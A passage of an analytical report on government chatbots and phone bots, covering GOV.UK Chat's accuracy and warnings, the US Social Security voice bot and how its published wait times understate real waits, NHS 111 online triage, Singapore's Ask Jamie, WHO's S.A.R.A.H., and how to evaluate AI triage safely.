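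The Times reported similar problems around the launch, based partly on the concerns of Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) lists childcare and capital gains tax among the examples. One exchange concerned Tax-Free Childcare, which tops up what working parents pay for childcare. A parent loses it if their expected adjusted net income (broadly, taxable income after certain deductions) is over £100,000. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an essay from an advisory firm, describes a question about someone whose income would rise from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly answered that the person would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

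The new income would be exactly £100,000, so the conclusion may be correct. But the explanation does not make clear that this is the limit, and another £100 of taxable savings interest would make the parent ineligible.

These tests cannot give an error rate, because the testers chose the questions, sometimes deliberately at the edge of a rule, and did not publish a full list with marks. LITRG suspected that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but pointed out that it had asked far fewer questions than GDS. LITRG's suspicion and the official figure could both be right, since the official figure is an average over all topics and tax questions often depend on facts that people do not think to mention. A separate score for tax would show whether LITRG was right.

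### The government's reply

DSIT rejected Neidle's criticism, telling National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). The department can defend the childcare answer if only the conclusion counts, but the answer is harder to defend by GDS's own criteria, which require every necessary detail. A parent about to reach the £100,000 limit clearly needs to know about it.

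The Government Digital Service's (GDS) general position is that any AI assistant makes some mistakes, that GOV.UK Chat does not give advice, and that users should check the linked pages. Because the chatbot covers all government guidance, GDS refuses to patch individual answers and accepts only improvements that work across all subjects. New York's technology office corrected some of the answers that the press reported, while other errors remained. GDS's approach is better in the long run, but a known wrong answer can stay in place until a general improvement fixes it.

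HMRC took the complaint more seriously. It runs a forum where outside members comment on its guidance. At the meeting on 27 May, they raised the chatbot's tendency to give a definite answer before the context. HMRC's *Guidance Strategy Forum notes* (2026) record that the authority agreed to investigate and to bring the chatbot back to the forum in September.

The rule against giving advice does little to solve this problem. It stopped Which? from learning about inheritance tax, although GOV.UK has public guidance on the subject. Yet it allowed a "no" to a pensioner who asked about her own money, which most people would take as advice. The rule seems to depend on how a question is worded. "How do I reduce" sounds like a request for advice and "do I need to" like a request for a fact, even though the answer to the second may depend just as much on the person's circumstances.

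Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was much more accurate than human staff. He may be right about the staff, given how poorly Canadian call-centre agents did in the Auditor General's test. But none of the research methods GDS lists involves asking helpline staff the same questions. The advisory firm's essay adds that a good adviser can also ask about other income, look at the caller's file or pass the case to a specialist. A fair comparison would account for those steps and for callers who never reach an adviser.

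### Trust in the GOV.UK name

Warnings and links protect only people who believe that an official answer can be wrong. In 2024 the Government Digital Service described two misunderstandings besides the belief that GOV.UK could not be wrong. Some people thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others were confident they would spot any mistake, but only someone who already knows the market value rule would notice that it is missing from the answer about the house.

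The team tried several ways of correcting these beliefs. It first put a short warning on the start page, then moved it to a separate page that people saw before they began. Neither worked well enough. For the website pilot, the chatbot displayed the warnings as a series of messages, pausing after each to give people time to read. Users then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained that the system could present false information confidently, and that all generative AI has this weakness, so that users would not think it was unique to GOV.UK Chat.

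GDS considered this level of understanding, just under 80%, much better than before. But it had worded the question slightly differently in earlier tests, so some of the rise may come from the change in wording.

The app has a shorter introduction than the website. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three screens. The first explains what the chatbot is for, the second warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources, and the third covers how GDS uses their conversations. The team also condensed the website's three opening messages into one. It reports that the text remained clear, but gives no new figure for how many people understand the risk.

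The chatbot now looks more official, too. In 2024 GDS gave it an avatar, animations and an emoji to set it apart from the rest of GOV.UK and show that it was an experiment. Testers took the crown logo as a sign that they could trust the chatbot. In the app, GDS has removed the avatar from the messages to save space and uses the colours of the new GOV.UK brand. Users have told the team that the chatbot feels more capable than they expected from a government.

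The links under each answer can have a similar effect. They began as a list that showed developers which pages the system had used, and GDS kept them because testers valued them. People used them to read more or for reassurance, and saw them as a mark of credibility. But a link may reassure someone who never opens it. LITRG advises people to read the whole answer, follow the links and take screenshots. Screenshots matter because the app keeps past conversations for only 90 days, and HMRC may query a tax return much later.

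The government's publicity makes the warnings harder to get across. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, uses the word "reliable" eight times and does not mention that the chatbot can be wrong. People who download the app because of the press release will see the first warning on the second introductory screen.

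## Voice bots on United States Social Security and tax phone lines

Anyone who phones the US Social Security Administration (SSA) reaches a bot first, whereas people have to open an app to use GOV.UK Chat. The SSA pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to about 75 million people. It put an AI voice bot on its national 800 number in April 2025. Since then, the agency has published a lot about how quickly it answers the phone but very little about whether the bot's answers are right.

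### What the bot does with a call

The clearest description comes from the agency's internal watchdog, in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Together with callers' accounts, it shows how a call proceeds:

1. The bot asks, "How can I help you today?" Callers can say "agent" to try to get past it.
2. If the software recognises one of 74 frequently asked questions, it gives the answer and asks whether the caller needs anything else. Other automated services on the line confirm benefits, check the status of a claim or order a replacement Medicare card.
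3. Callers who ask for an employee during working hours join a queue. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, they can hang up and keep their place for a callback.
4. The system tries the callback three times. The agency cancels any callbacks its staff have not made by the end of the day, and does not carry them over to the next.

*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, from AARP, the organisation for older Americans, describes the bot as generative AI. But the bot's fixed list of 74 questions and callers' reports of canned replies suggest something closer to a rule-based chatbot that can understand speech. Like Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, it is more likely to give a prepared answer that does not fit the caller's case than to make up a rule.

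It is unclear who built the bot. The Inspector General mentions a vendor but does not name it. A table that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Susan Collins in 2026 shows that the field offices' phones run on Amazon Web Services, and the auditors describe the field offices and the 800 number as sharing one platform. The bot therefore probably runs on Amazon's technology, but it is still unclear who wrote the 74 answers or who can change them.

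### Staff cuts and an earlier version

The agency introduced the bot while its staff was shrinking. In its list of achievements for the first 100 days of the Trump administration, the Social Security Administration (2025) reported that over 3,000 employees had left voluntarily, about 2,000 support staff had agreed to move to frontline jobs, and automation was handling about 30% of calls. Full-time permanent staff fell 15%, from 56,645 in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September, to 48,430 in April 2026. Employees available for the 800 number fell from about 4,670 in October 2024 to 4,050 in June 2025.

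Former officials say the agency already had a bot and had held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, its chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News for *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* that her team had wanted to clean up the policy data behind the bot first. She said consistent and accurate answers would have taken more time, and that the new leadership had chosen to "go fast and fix it later". Kathleen Romig, another former official, had heard from a former executive that the agency was using standard answers without adapting them to individual situations.

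These critics served the previous administration, some of the others spoke anonymously, and none of them gave test results. The agency did not answer KFF Health News's questions. But these accounts match what callers heard, and four senators raised similar concerns in a June 2025 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025). They wrote that the agency had reportedly done only limited pilot testing. They asked what measures it had used before extending the bot to its 1,200 field offices, and how the bot determined that it had answered a question before hanging up.

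The senators also pointed to an algorithm that the agency had introduced that spring to detect fraud in claims made by telephone. It flagged two of more than 110,000 claims as potentially fraudulent and slowed claims processing by 25%, and the agency soon dropped it.

### The agency's case

The old phone system could hold about 12,000 calls before callers began to hear that all lines were busy, while some queues on the new platform can hold 40,000. Automation also helps the many callers who want something simple. A bot that gives them an office address at midnight, for example, saves them a wait and frees staff for harder cases.

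Frank Bisignano, a former Wall Street executive who became Social Security commissioner in 2025, calls this "digital-first" service. He told the Associated Press that callers could choose between the technology and a person (ABC News, *After long waits at the Social Security Administration*, 2026).

The agency also faced a surge of calls after the Social Security Fairness Act, which took effect in January 2025, changed the benefits of more than 3.2 million people. In March 2025, 29% of attempts to reach an employee ended with a message to call back later. Even a mediocre bot could improve on that if it let the callers it couldn't help reach a person.

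### What callers heard

John McGing, a former Social Security employee, phoned on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claim back. The bot kept repeating general answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached an employee only when the bot malfunctioned.

AARP's staff called Social Security's 800 number about 25 times in autumn 2025. When a tester asked how to estimate her benefit, the bot gave a general recommendation to use the agency's website and said she could hang up if she was finished. When she repeated the question word for word, the bot said she could get an estimate online, but most of its answer was about how to apply. On other calls, it could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors.

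The Social Security bot also failed to distinguish retirement benefits from Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a safety-net payment that the same agency runs. This is a serious mistake because retirement benefits depend on a person's work record, while SSI has strict limits on income and savings. A retired worker with savings who hears the SSI rules could conclude that she does not qualify for retirement benefits she has earned. AARP acknowledged that its test was not scientific, and it gave no error rate.

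Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, described a client who called to ask whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The bot replied with information about a railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships. It cut off other clients after classifying their questions as answered. Dama also said that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, which carries more weight coming from a critic. She still objected that many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a person to help them work out what to ask.

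Callers who give up on the bot do not always reach a person. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to change her bank details. She asked for a callback that she says never came, and she was locked out of her online account. Her payments stopped until a senator's office intervened. The rule that cancels callbacks not made by the end of the day may explain what happened to her request.

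Staff make mistakes with the same benefits. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a review of 120 widows and widowers. For 37 of them, employees had not recorded whether they had explained the option of taking a survivor's benefit first and delaying the retirement claim, which can mean higher payments later. No one has published a test of the agency's telephone staff like the Canadian auditors' calls, so there is no human baseline for the bot.

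### How an hour's wait became 16 minutes

The agency's main measure is the "average speed of answer", which is supposed to show how long callers wait on hold before they speak to an employee. If a caller accepts a callback as soon as the system offers one, the agency counts her wait as zero, however long the callback takes.

In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), employees spoke to 9.3 million callers who had waited on hold and 23.8 million whom they called back. The first group waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, and the Inspector General gives the average wait for a callback as 108.6 minutes. These figures are enough to rebuild the average:

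| | Calls | Average real wait | Wait in the agency's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on hold | 9.3 million | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Took a callback | 23.8 million | 108.6 minutes | 0 minutes |
| All calls answered by staff | 33.1 million | about 95 minutes | about 17 minutes |

In the last column, spreading 9.3 million waits of 59 minutes over 33.1 million calls gives an average of 16.6 minutes. The agency published 15.9, and the small difference probably comes from rounding and from how the yearly averages were calculated. The typical caller who spoke to an employee had therefore waited over an hour and a half, about six times the published figure.

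Waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than listening to hold music, so the two shouldn't be treated as the same. But an hour's wait for a callback shouldn't count as zero minutes, because the caller may have to keep her phone with her and reach the agency before it closes.

The formula can also make a worsening service look better. Suppose ten callers each wait 20 minutes on hold, so the published average is 20 minutes. The next month the wait grows to an hour, and eight of the ten accept a callback while the other two stay on hold. Because the formula counts each callback as a wait of zero, the published average falls to 12 minutes, although everyone now waits three times as long.

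People who never got through are missing altogether. About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without service. Some callers hung up while waiting, some missed the callback or never received it, and others reached a busy line. Those who hung up while waiting had waited 22 to 38 minutes on average, depending on the month.

### What the auditors confirmed

Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff timed their own calls in June 2025 and waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes to reach an employee without a callback. Many of their calls dropped. The agency's own figure for callers who stayed on hold that month was 64.5 minutes, while its published average was 13.3 minutes. Warren then asked the Inspector General, with Bisignano's agreement, to check whether the public information was accurate and complete.

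The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and found that they were accurate. They also concluded that service had improved, and the less flattering measures support them:

| | Published average | Average time on hold | Average wait for a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 12.7 minutes | 51 minutes | 109 minutes |
| January 2025 | 29.7 minutes | 100 minutes | 152 minutes |
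| September 2025 | 7.0 minutes | 19 minutes | 62 minutes |

The Social Security Administration's press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) quotes these conclusions and presents them as settling the dispute. Bisignano said the results would surprise nobody who had followed the agency's progress. The release is right that the result was accurate, in the narrow sense that the agency had applied its own formula correctly. But it calls the result the "average wait time", which is the wrong description for the 72% of staff-answered callers who took a callback.

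In March 2025 the agency's website included the average time on hold and the average wait for a callback. By July the agency had removed both. Bisignano told members of Congress that such figures were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, but people need them to decide whether to phone or drive to an office.

The voice bot probably explains only part of the drop in wait times. The published average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when the agency assigned about 1,000 field-office employees to the 800 number each day. The auditors noted that the two coincided but did not examine what happened to the employees' field-office work.

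### Why handling a call is not the same as helping

Containment, the share of calls that end without reaching a person, is a poor measure of safety because it does not show whether the caller got a correct answer. Three calls about survivors' benefits would all count as contained if one caller heard the right rule, another heard the SSI rules, believed them and did not apply, and a third hung up after hearing the same irrelevant answer twice. Managers like the measure because the phone system can calculate it automatically and it translates directly into staff time saved.

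The SSA's version is slightly stricter. It counts a call as handled by automation if the caller received at least one response or completed a task and did not go on to an employee. Callers who hang up before either happens count as abandoned, and there were 3.8 million between May and September 2025. But the third caller in the example would count as served, and so would anyone the bot disconnected after a wrong answer. If the third caller phoned again and the same thing happened, the agency would count two callers served.

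This gives an agency an incentive to make it harder to reach a person, which is what McGing experienced, because that raises the share of calls handled by automation. The figure also counts tasks and answers to questions together. A replacement Medicare card leaves a record that the agency can check, but the phone data don't show whether a caller who asked about her late husband's pension was told the right rule.

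Until April 2025, the Social Security Administration counted automated responses instead of calls, so a person who asked about a replacement card and the address of an office counted twice. The agency's figures imply that automation handled about 3.5 million calls a month from October 2024 to April 2025, but only about 2 million a month after the correction. Some of the fall may be real, since the surge in calls over the Social Security Fairness Act had passed. The widely quoted claim that the agency served 65% more callers in fiscal 2025 than in the previous year includes the uncorrected months.

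The agency's survey after each call goes only to people who spoke to an employee, so the 87% of respondents who said their issue was resolved on the first contact do not include anyone who dealt only with the bot. To give feedback, those callers have to find a general form on the website.

The Social Security Administration told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls to find problems, but it has not published the results. The agency's web page on its use of AI, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory of its AI systems, but gives no accuracy figures. The Inspector General's audit covered waiting times and call counts, not the content of the answers.

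Checking the bot would be easier than checking Charlie, because specialists could review all 74 answers in a few days. They would then need to grade a random sample of calls, including calls where no prepared answer was right and the bot should have passed the caller to an employee.

### Fiscal year 2026

The Social Security Administration's published average phone wait was 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, down from 28 in fiscal 2024, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news report of the agency's October announcement. The agency also reported that no callers had got a busy signal in the last six months and that automation handled 40% of calls.

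In August, the Social Security Administration (2026) had made a bolder claim, that waits had fallen 98%, from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. The table sent to Senator Collins shows that 34 minutes was the average for only October 2023 to April 2024, so the August release compared seven bad months with one good month. The release also gave no waiting time for callbacks, so outsiders cannot tell how many callers reached an employee that quickly.

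The same table allows a fairer comparison because it covers the same seven months of each year and includes both the 800 number and the field offices' own lines.

| | October 2023–April 2024 | October 2025–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 81.7 million | 80.4 million |
| Calls answered by staff | 31.0 million | 34.7 million |
| Calls handled by automation | 6.7 million | 18.9 million |

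A smaller agency received almost the same number of calls, and its staff answered 12% more of them. This is an improvement however callbacks are counted. But automation accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in people served, and the published figures do not show whether callers got the right answer on those 12 million extra calls.

The figures also partly support critics who say the agency has moved its bottlenecks around. Staff answered 40% more calls on the 800 number but 20% fewer on the field offices' lines, where automation now handles millions of calls. However, waits for office visitors fell from about 30 minutes to 21.

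### Voice bots at the tax agency

Bisignano is also chief executive of the IRS. The IRS put voice bots on some of its phone lines in early 2022, three years before Social Security did. At first the bots answered simple questions about payments. Starting that June, callers who owed tax could also use them to set up or change a payment plan after verifying their identity.

A payment plan is easier to check than a spoken answer, because the plan either exists or does not when the call ends. Containment (handling a call without an employee) is therefore a more informative measure on a line that sets up payment plans. But it would not show whether the caller could afford the instalments, or whether an employee would have told her about relief for people in financial hardship.

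The IRS's main telephone measure, the "level of service", leaves out many calls, including those that automation handles, so despite its name it is not the share of callers who reach an employee. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, has criticised the measure for years as misleading. Social Security has the opposite problem, because it adds calls that end with a bot to the number of people served.

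## Public health chatbots and symptom checkers

A health chatbot's mistake can lead someone having a heart attack to stay home, or send people to hospital who only needed a pharmacist, whereas a tax chatbot's mistake usually costs someone money. NHS 111 online, the symptom checker for England's National Health Service, and Ask Jamie, a chatbot on the Singapore health ministry's website, both relied on older, rule-based techniques. The World Health Organization (WHO) built its assistant, S.A.R.A.H., on an LLM, and US government clinicians now use LLM chat tools too.

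### How NHS 111 online reaches an outcome

NHS 111 is the number that people in England call about urgent problems that are not clearly emergencies. In 2017 the NHS piloted four online versions. It kept the one adapted from NHS Pathways, the question system its call handlers already used, and by December 2018 this version covered all of England. Turner, Knowles and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, an independent evaluation led from the University of Sheffield, and the NHS's own description show how a session works:

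1. The user enters her postcode and confirms that she has none of six symptoms that could mean a life-threatening condition. If she cannot rule them out, the service tells her to call 999 and the session ends.
2. She enters her age and sex. The service sends parents of children under five to the phone line.
3. She chooses her main symptom from about 120 topics.
4. She answers a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.
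5. The service tells her where to seek help and lists places nearby. It does not give a diagnosis. If her answers suggest that she should speak to a nurse, it offers a callback, but she cannot request one herself.

The order of the questions makes the service cautious. NHS Digital's *How it works* explains that the service asks about life-threatening problems first and less urgent ones later, so a long session usually means a minor problem. The software does not look for the most likely cause of a symptom. Much chest pain has a harmless cause, but a user has to get through the questions about dangerous causes before reaching a milder outcome. This caution suits a service in which nobody sees the patient and most users never speak to a clinician.

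According to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*, people completed 661,987 sessions on NHS 111 online in April 2024. The service recommended an ambulance in 10% of them, emergency treatment in 11% and primary care, such as a GP, in 43%. Only 8% ended with advice on self-care.

The fixed questions have a practical advantage over an LLM because the same answers always produce the same outcome, and clinicians can trace a bad recommendation to the question that led to it. A national clinical governance group oversees the question system, which half of England's ambulance services also use, according to RCGP's *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. The disadvantage is that the service handles one symptom at a time and cannot advise on conditions users already know they have, although a mild symptom can be serious in someone with a long-term illness.

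### Little relief for the phone line

The NHS hoped that the website would take over some of the phone line's work, as a similar service in Australia had done. Turner and colleagues compared call numbers before and after the launch in 18 of 38 areas. For every 1,000 online contacts, the number of calls that staff assessed rose by 1.3%. The true figure could be between a fall of 0.4% and a rise of 2.9%, so the website probably made little difference. The study had no comparison area without the website and covered only its first year.

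Most online contacts therefore seem to have been additional. In a survey, 43% of online users said they would not have contacted any other service, compared with 5% of callers. Some of this new demand is welcome, since 35% of online users did not want to use the phone, and a website can help people who find calls difficult.

An online session cost the NHS about £1 and a call about £11.40, but a session saves money only if it replaces a call. The evaluation calculated that the website and phone line together would cost less than the phone line alone if at least 38% of online contacts replaced a call. Its abstract gives the threshold as 38% of telephone contacts, but the calculation uses online contacts. The website would therefore have needed to replace about 750,000 calls in 2019, and the evaluation found no sign of a shift on that scale.

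It is harder to tell whether the advice was safe. The evaluation surveyed users on whether their health problem had improved after seven days, but its data could not show whether recommendations of emergency care were clinically appropriate. Its review of earlier research found weak evidence on the safety of symptom checkers. The evaluation found that online users were less likely than callers to follow the advice fully (67.5% against 88%) and more likely to contact no health service in the following week (31% against 16%). Only 0.7% of the online users invited to the survey responded, and someone who became seriously ill after bad advice is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

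Phone staff said that if a caller did not answer a callback, staff could try back-up contact details and consider sending help, but they had no way to reach an online user who had typed the wrong number. One staff member worried about people who reported taking several extra types of painkiller and then did not pick up.

### The cost of caution

The best evidence on over-cautious triage comes from the phone line, which uses the same question system. A call handler without medical training goes through the questions, and a clinician, usually a nurse, then reassesses about half of callers. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) linked 98,946 of these calls, made in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020, to hospital records for the following 24 hours. The last row of the table, calculated from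 the study's counts, covers the 3,003 patients whom staff at A&E, the hospital emergency department, placed in the two most urgent of five categories.

| | Call handler using NHS Pathways | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Callers rated as needing care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Share of them who went to A&E | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of all A&E patients rated as needing care within six hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
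| Most urgent A&E patients rated as able to wait longer than six hours | 159 (5.3%) | 493 (16.4%) |

The call handlers put three and a half times as many people in the urgent group as the clinicians did, and about four in five of those people did not go to A&E. But the call handlers missed far fewer of the sickest patients. If the NHS adjusted the questions to match the clinicians' judgement, it would save many urgent appointments but underrate more people who needed help quickly.

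The comparison is not entirely fair to either group. Callers heard the clinician's advice last, and many presumably followed it, which would make the clinicians' ratings look more accurate than they were. Care within two hours can also mean a GP's appointment, so that rating was not necessarily a false alarm when a caller didn't go to A&E. The study also left out callers who, after the first assessment, were sent straight to an ambulance or A&E or were told to look after themselves.

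Over-caution uses up staff time and makes other patients wait. In an earlier study that Turner and colleagues cite, GPs reviewed A&E referrals from telephone triage and judged that 73% could have gone to a lower level of care. People can also learn to ignore over-cautious advice. The website recommended emergency care about as often as the phone line, which did so in roughly one contact in five. But only 1% of the online users surveyed said they had contacted the ambulance service in the following week, and 7% said they had gone to A&E.

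Most of those who stayed away were probably right to. But a person having a heart attack sees the same advice as the many who are not, and she has less reason to follow it if she believes the service often recommends emergency care unnecessarily. An LLM that sent fewer people to A&E could therefore be an improvement, provided it did not do so by missing emergencies.

### Ask Jamie and the wrong prepared answer

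Singapore's government put a chatbot called Ask Jamie on agency websites to answer questions in each agency's field. Smart Nation Singapore's *Responding to COVID-19 with technology* (2020) listed it among the country's tools for responding to the pandemic. In early October 2021, someone told the health ministry's version that their daughter had tested positive for COVID-19 and asked what to do. The chatbot recommended using condoms, or abstaining from sex, for at least the length of a female partner's pregnancy.

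The Ministry of Health's Ask Jamie chatbot answered a question about antigen rapid tests with advice on polio vaccines, according to Marketing-Interactive's *MOH suspends 'Ask Jamie' chatbot for misaligned responses to COVID-19 queries*. How (2021) reports in *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions* that screenshots spread on WhatsApp and Reddit, where one post had about 3,200 upvotes by 5 October. The ministry had taken the chatbot down by then. Malay Mail (2021) dates the suspension to 4 October and describes it as temporary.

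Tech Wire Asia's *Is it time to say goodbye to Singapore's "Ask Jamie" AI chatbots?* reports that, according to GovTech, the government's technology agency, Jamie used language processing to interpret a question and respond with a suitable answer. In this case, the software seems to have matched a question about an infected relative to an entry about a different infection, rather than making up an answer. The advice on condoms was probably correct for that other disease. It reads like guidance on Zika, a virus that can spread through sex and harm an unborn child.

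Programs of this kind usually score each prepared answer against the question and display the best match. Without a high enough minimum score, they display an answer even when none fits. A higher minimum would produce more "I don't know" replies, which the US immigration service worked to reduce in its chatbot Emma, but for health questions such a reply is usually safer than an answer that doesn't fit.

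The mismatch here was so obvious that it probably misled nobody. But an outdated isolation rule would have seemed to answer the question and attracted no attention on Reddit. The ministry also reacted much faster than New York City, which kept its business chatbot online for almost two years after reporters showed that it gave unlawful advice. Errors are easier to fix when answers are prepared in advance, because staff can see which entry the software chose and correct the match. It is unclear exactly what the ministry changed or when the chatbot returned.

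### S.A.R.A.H. at the World Health Organization

WHO introduced S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health) on 2 April 2024. It was a talking, humanlike figure on a screen that gave basic health information and responded to the user's facial expressions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that WHO saw it as part of a campaign to develop technology that could ease the worldwide shortage of health workers. WHO invited researchers to use the assistant in their studies. Alain Labrique, WHO's director of digital health, stressed that it did not replace a clinician's advice.

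The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, according to South China Morning Post's *AI-powered world health chatbot is flubbing some answers*. Its knowledge was therefore two and a half years old at launch. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether hepatitis deaths were increasing, which a recent WHO report had addressed, the assistant could give the figures only after a second prompt told it to check WHO's website (The Star, *AI-powered World Health chatbot is flubbing some answers*, 2024). When asked where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC, it had no answer.

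The hepatitis question was within the job of a global health agency, though the mammogram question arguably was not. WHO's website had the right information, but the assistant did not use it until the user told it to look, and a user could hardly be expected to know about the new report. GOV.UK Chat and Canada's AI Answers avoid this problem by searching official pages for every question they accept.

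Politico's testers spent hours with the assistant and found it sometimes brilliant and sometimes deeply unhelpful. It often contradicted itself when they repeated a question (*The WHO’s broken bot*, 2024). Neither news outlet measured how often it was wrong.

WHO called S.A.R.A.H. a prototype, warned that its answers might not be accurate, and disclaimed responsibility for anything it generated. These disclaimers protect WHO more than users, because an assistant with a sympathetic face and WHO's name encourages people to trust it, as the crown logo did for testers of GOV.UK Chat. It is unclear what WHO has since done with S.A.R.A.H., and it does not appear to have published an evaluation.

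### When people use the model themselves

S.A.R.A.H.'s errors came partly from an old model, and a better one would fix some of them. But a model that can give the right answer does not necessarily help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in an Oxford-led, preregistered randomised experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They asked about 1,300 members of the public to judge medical scenarios and compared people who used LLMs with a control group.

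The models did far better on the scenarios alone than people did with the models' help, because information got lost in the conversations. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither high scores on medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients had predicted how badly people would do, and warns that unsupervised use could give false reassurance. People may describe a real illness more carefully than a scenario because it is their own, or less carefully because they are frightened. The newest models of late 2026 may also ask better questions than the ones in the experiment. However, the experiment tested people's conversations with the models, which ordinary benchmarks leave out.

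Users can leave out information a chatbot needs, and they can miss or forget information it gives them. Suppose a man asks an LLM about a sore calf without mentioning that he took a long flight two days earlier. The model may suggest a strain, although the flight would have raised the possibility of a blood clot. If it does list a clot, but fourth among five possible causes, he may remember only the first. A simulated patient, usually another program given the full case description, is much less likely to leave out the flight.

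The student who did not know that her Migration Notice mattered had the same problem. NHS 111 online handles it crudely but quite well, because it asks everyone with a given symptom about the danger signs, even if they would not have thought to mention them. In an open conversation, the user has to guess which facts are important unless the model asks for them.

### LLMs in the clinic and in the NHS App

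Clinicians are better placed than patients to notice a wrong answer, but only if they check it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national health system for former members of the armed forces, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Its inspector general began a review in October 2025. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued in January before the review was finished, warned the department of a potential risk to patients from using these tools in care and medical records.

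The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on 11 June with three recommendations. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) summarises the main problems. Clinicians were using the tools to document patients' care, although neither tool was designed for clinical work. The department had not classified the tools as "high-impact", a federal category that requires extra testing and monitoring. It also did not centrally evaluate the prompts staff used or the text the tools produced.

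The inspector general concluded that this limited the department's ability to monitor errors, so a lack of reported harm would be weak evidence of safety. If a summary leaves out an allergy, for example, the next doctor may read it as a complete record and never learn that software wrote it.

England plans to go further and offer AI triage directly to patients. In July 2026 the government announced that a tool in the NHS App would assess symptoms and direct people to a GP, a pharmacy or A&E. It expects the tool to reach 200,000 patients in the first year and all users by April 2028. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reports the government's claim that a trial at a Sussex practice cut phone queues for GP appointments by 29%, but says nobody had independently published the figure. No NHS trial of AI triage appears to have published results on safety.

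A shorter queue is good for patients, but it is as poor a measure of safety as containment is on the US Social Security line. The queue would shrink just as much if the tool wrongly sent people with serious symptoms to a pharmacy.

### What to measure before an LLM replaces a triage line

The most important number is the share of seriously ill people whom the LLM tells to wait. The NHS could measure it as Sexton and colleagues did, by linking each session to hospital records, and compare it with the 5.3% that call handlers missed. The measurement needs many users, because only about 3% of the callers in that study were among the most urgent A&E patients. A trial would need about 10,000 users to include 300 such patients, and its estimate of a 5% miss rate would be uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way. The NHS App's first year could provide enough users even if only one patient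 in ten tried the tool for an urgent problem.

The second number is how many people the LLM sends to urgent care unnecessarily. Both numbers are needed, because a tool that sent everyone to urgent care would miss nobody who needed it, and one that told everyone to stay at home would send nobody there unnecessarily.

The test would need real patients to type their own descriptions. The NHS could cheaply feed old NHS 111 answers to a model, but those answers already contain the facts the fixed questions brought out, so the test would skip the step where people in the Oxford-led experiment struggled. Randomly assigning patients to the LLM or the existing service would also prevent the bias Turner and colleagues faced, since people who choose a website tend to be younger and probably less ill than people who phone.

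The trial would have to follow everyone who started a session, including those who gave up halfway or ignored the advice. Researchers should report results separately for young children, who made up more than a third of the very urgent cases that clinicians underrated in Sexton's study, and for people who write in limited English. They should also enter the same description several times, because S.A.R.A.H. and New York's chatbot both changed their answers when people repeated a question.

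A smaller step that would need less proof is to have an LLM read a patient's own description and suggest which of the 120 topics fits best, leaving the safety questions and the outcome to the existing system. The main new risk would be choosing the wrong topic, as happened with Ask Jamie, and clinicians could check for this by reviewing a sample of matches.

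## America.gov and political control of a government chatbot

New York's chatbot gave unlawful advice by accident, since nobody at City Hall wanted landlords to turn away tenants with vouchers. But whoever runs a chatbot can also change its answers on purpose. President Trump unveiled America.gov, a US federal portal with an AI assistant, on 29 September 2026, and within hours reporters raised the suspicion that its operators had done this.

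### One chat box for the federal government

America.gov opens with a box for typing a question. People can also ask aloud in English, Spanish or French, or upload a PDF, such as a letter from an agency, and ask about it. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the answers draw on more than 29,000 official sources. According to the site, every answer comes from official government websites and links to them.

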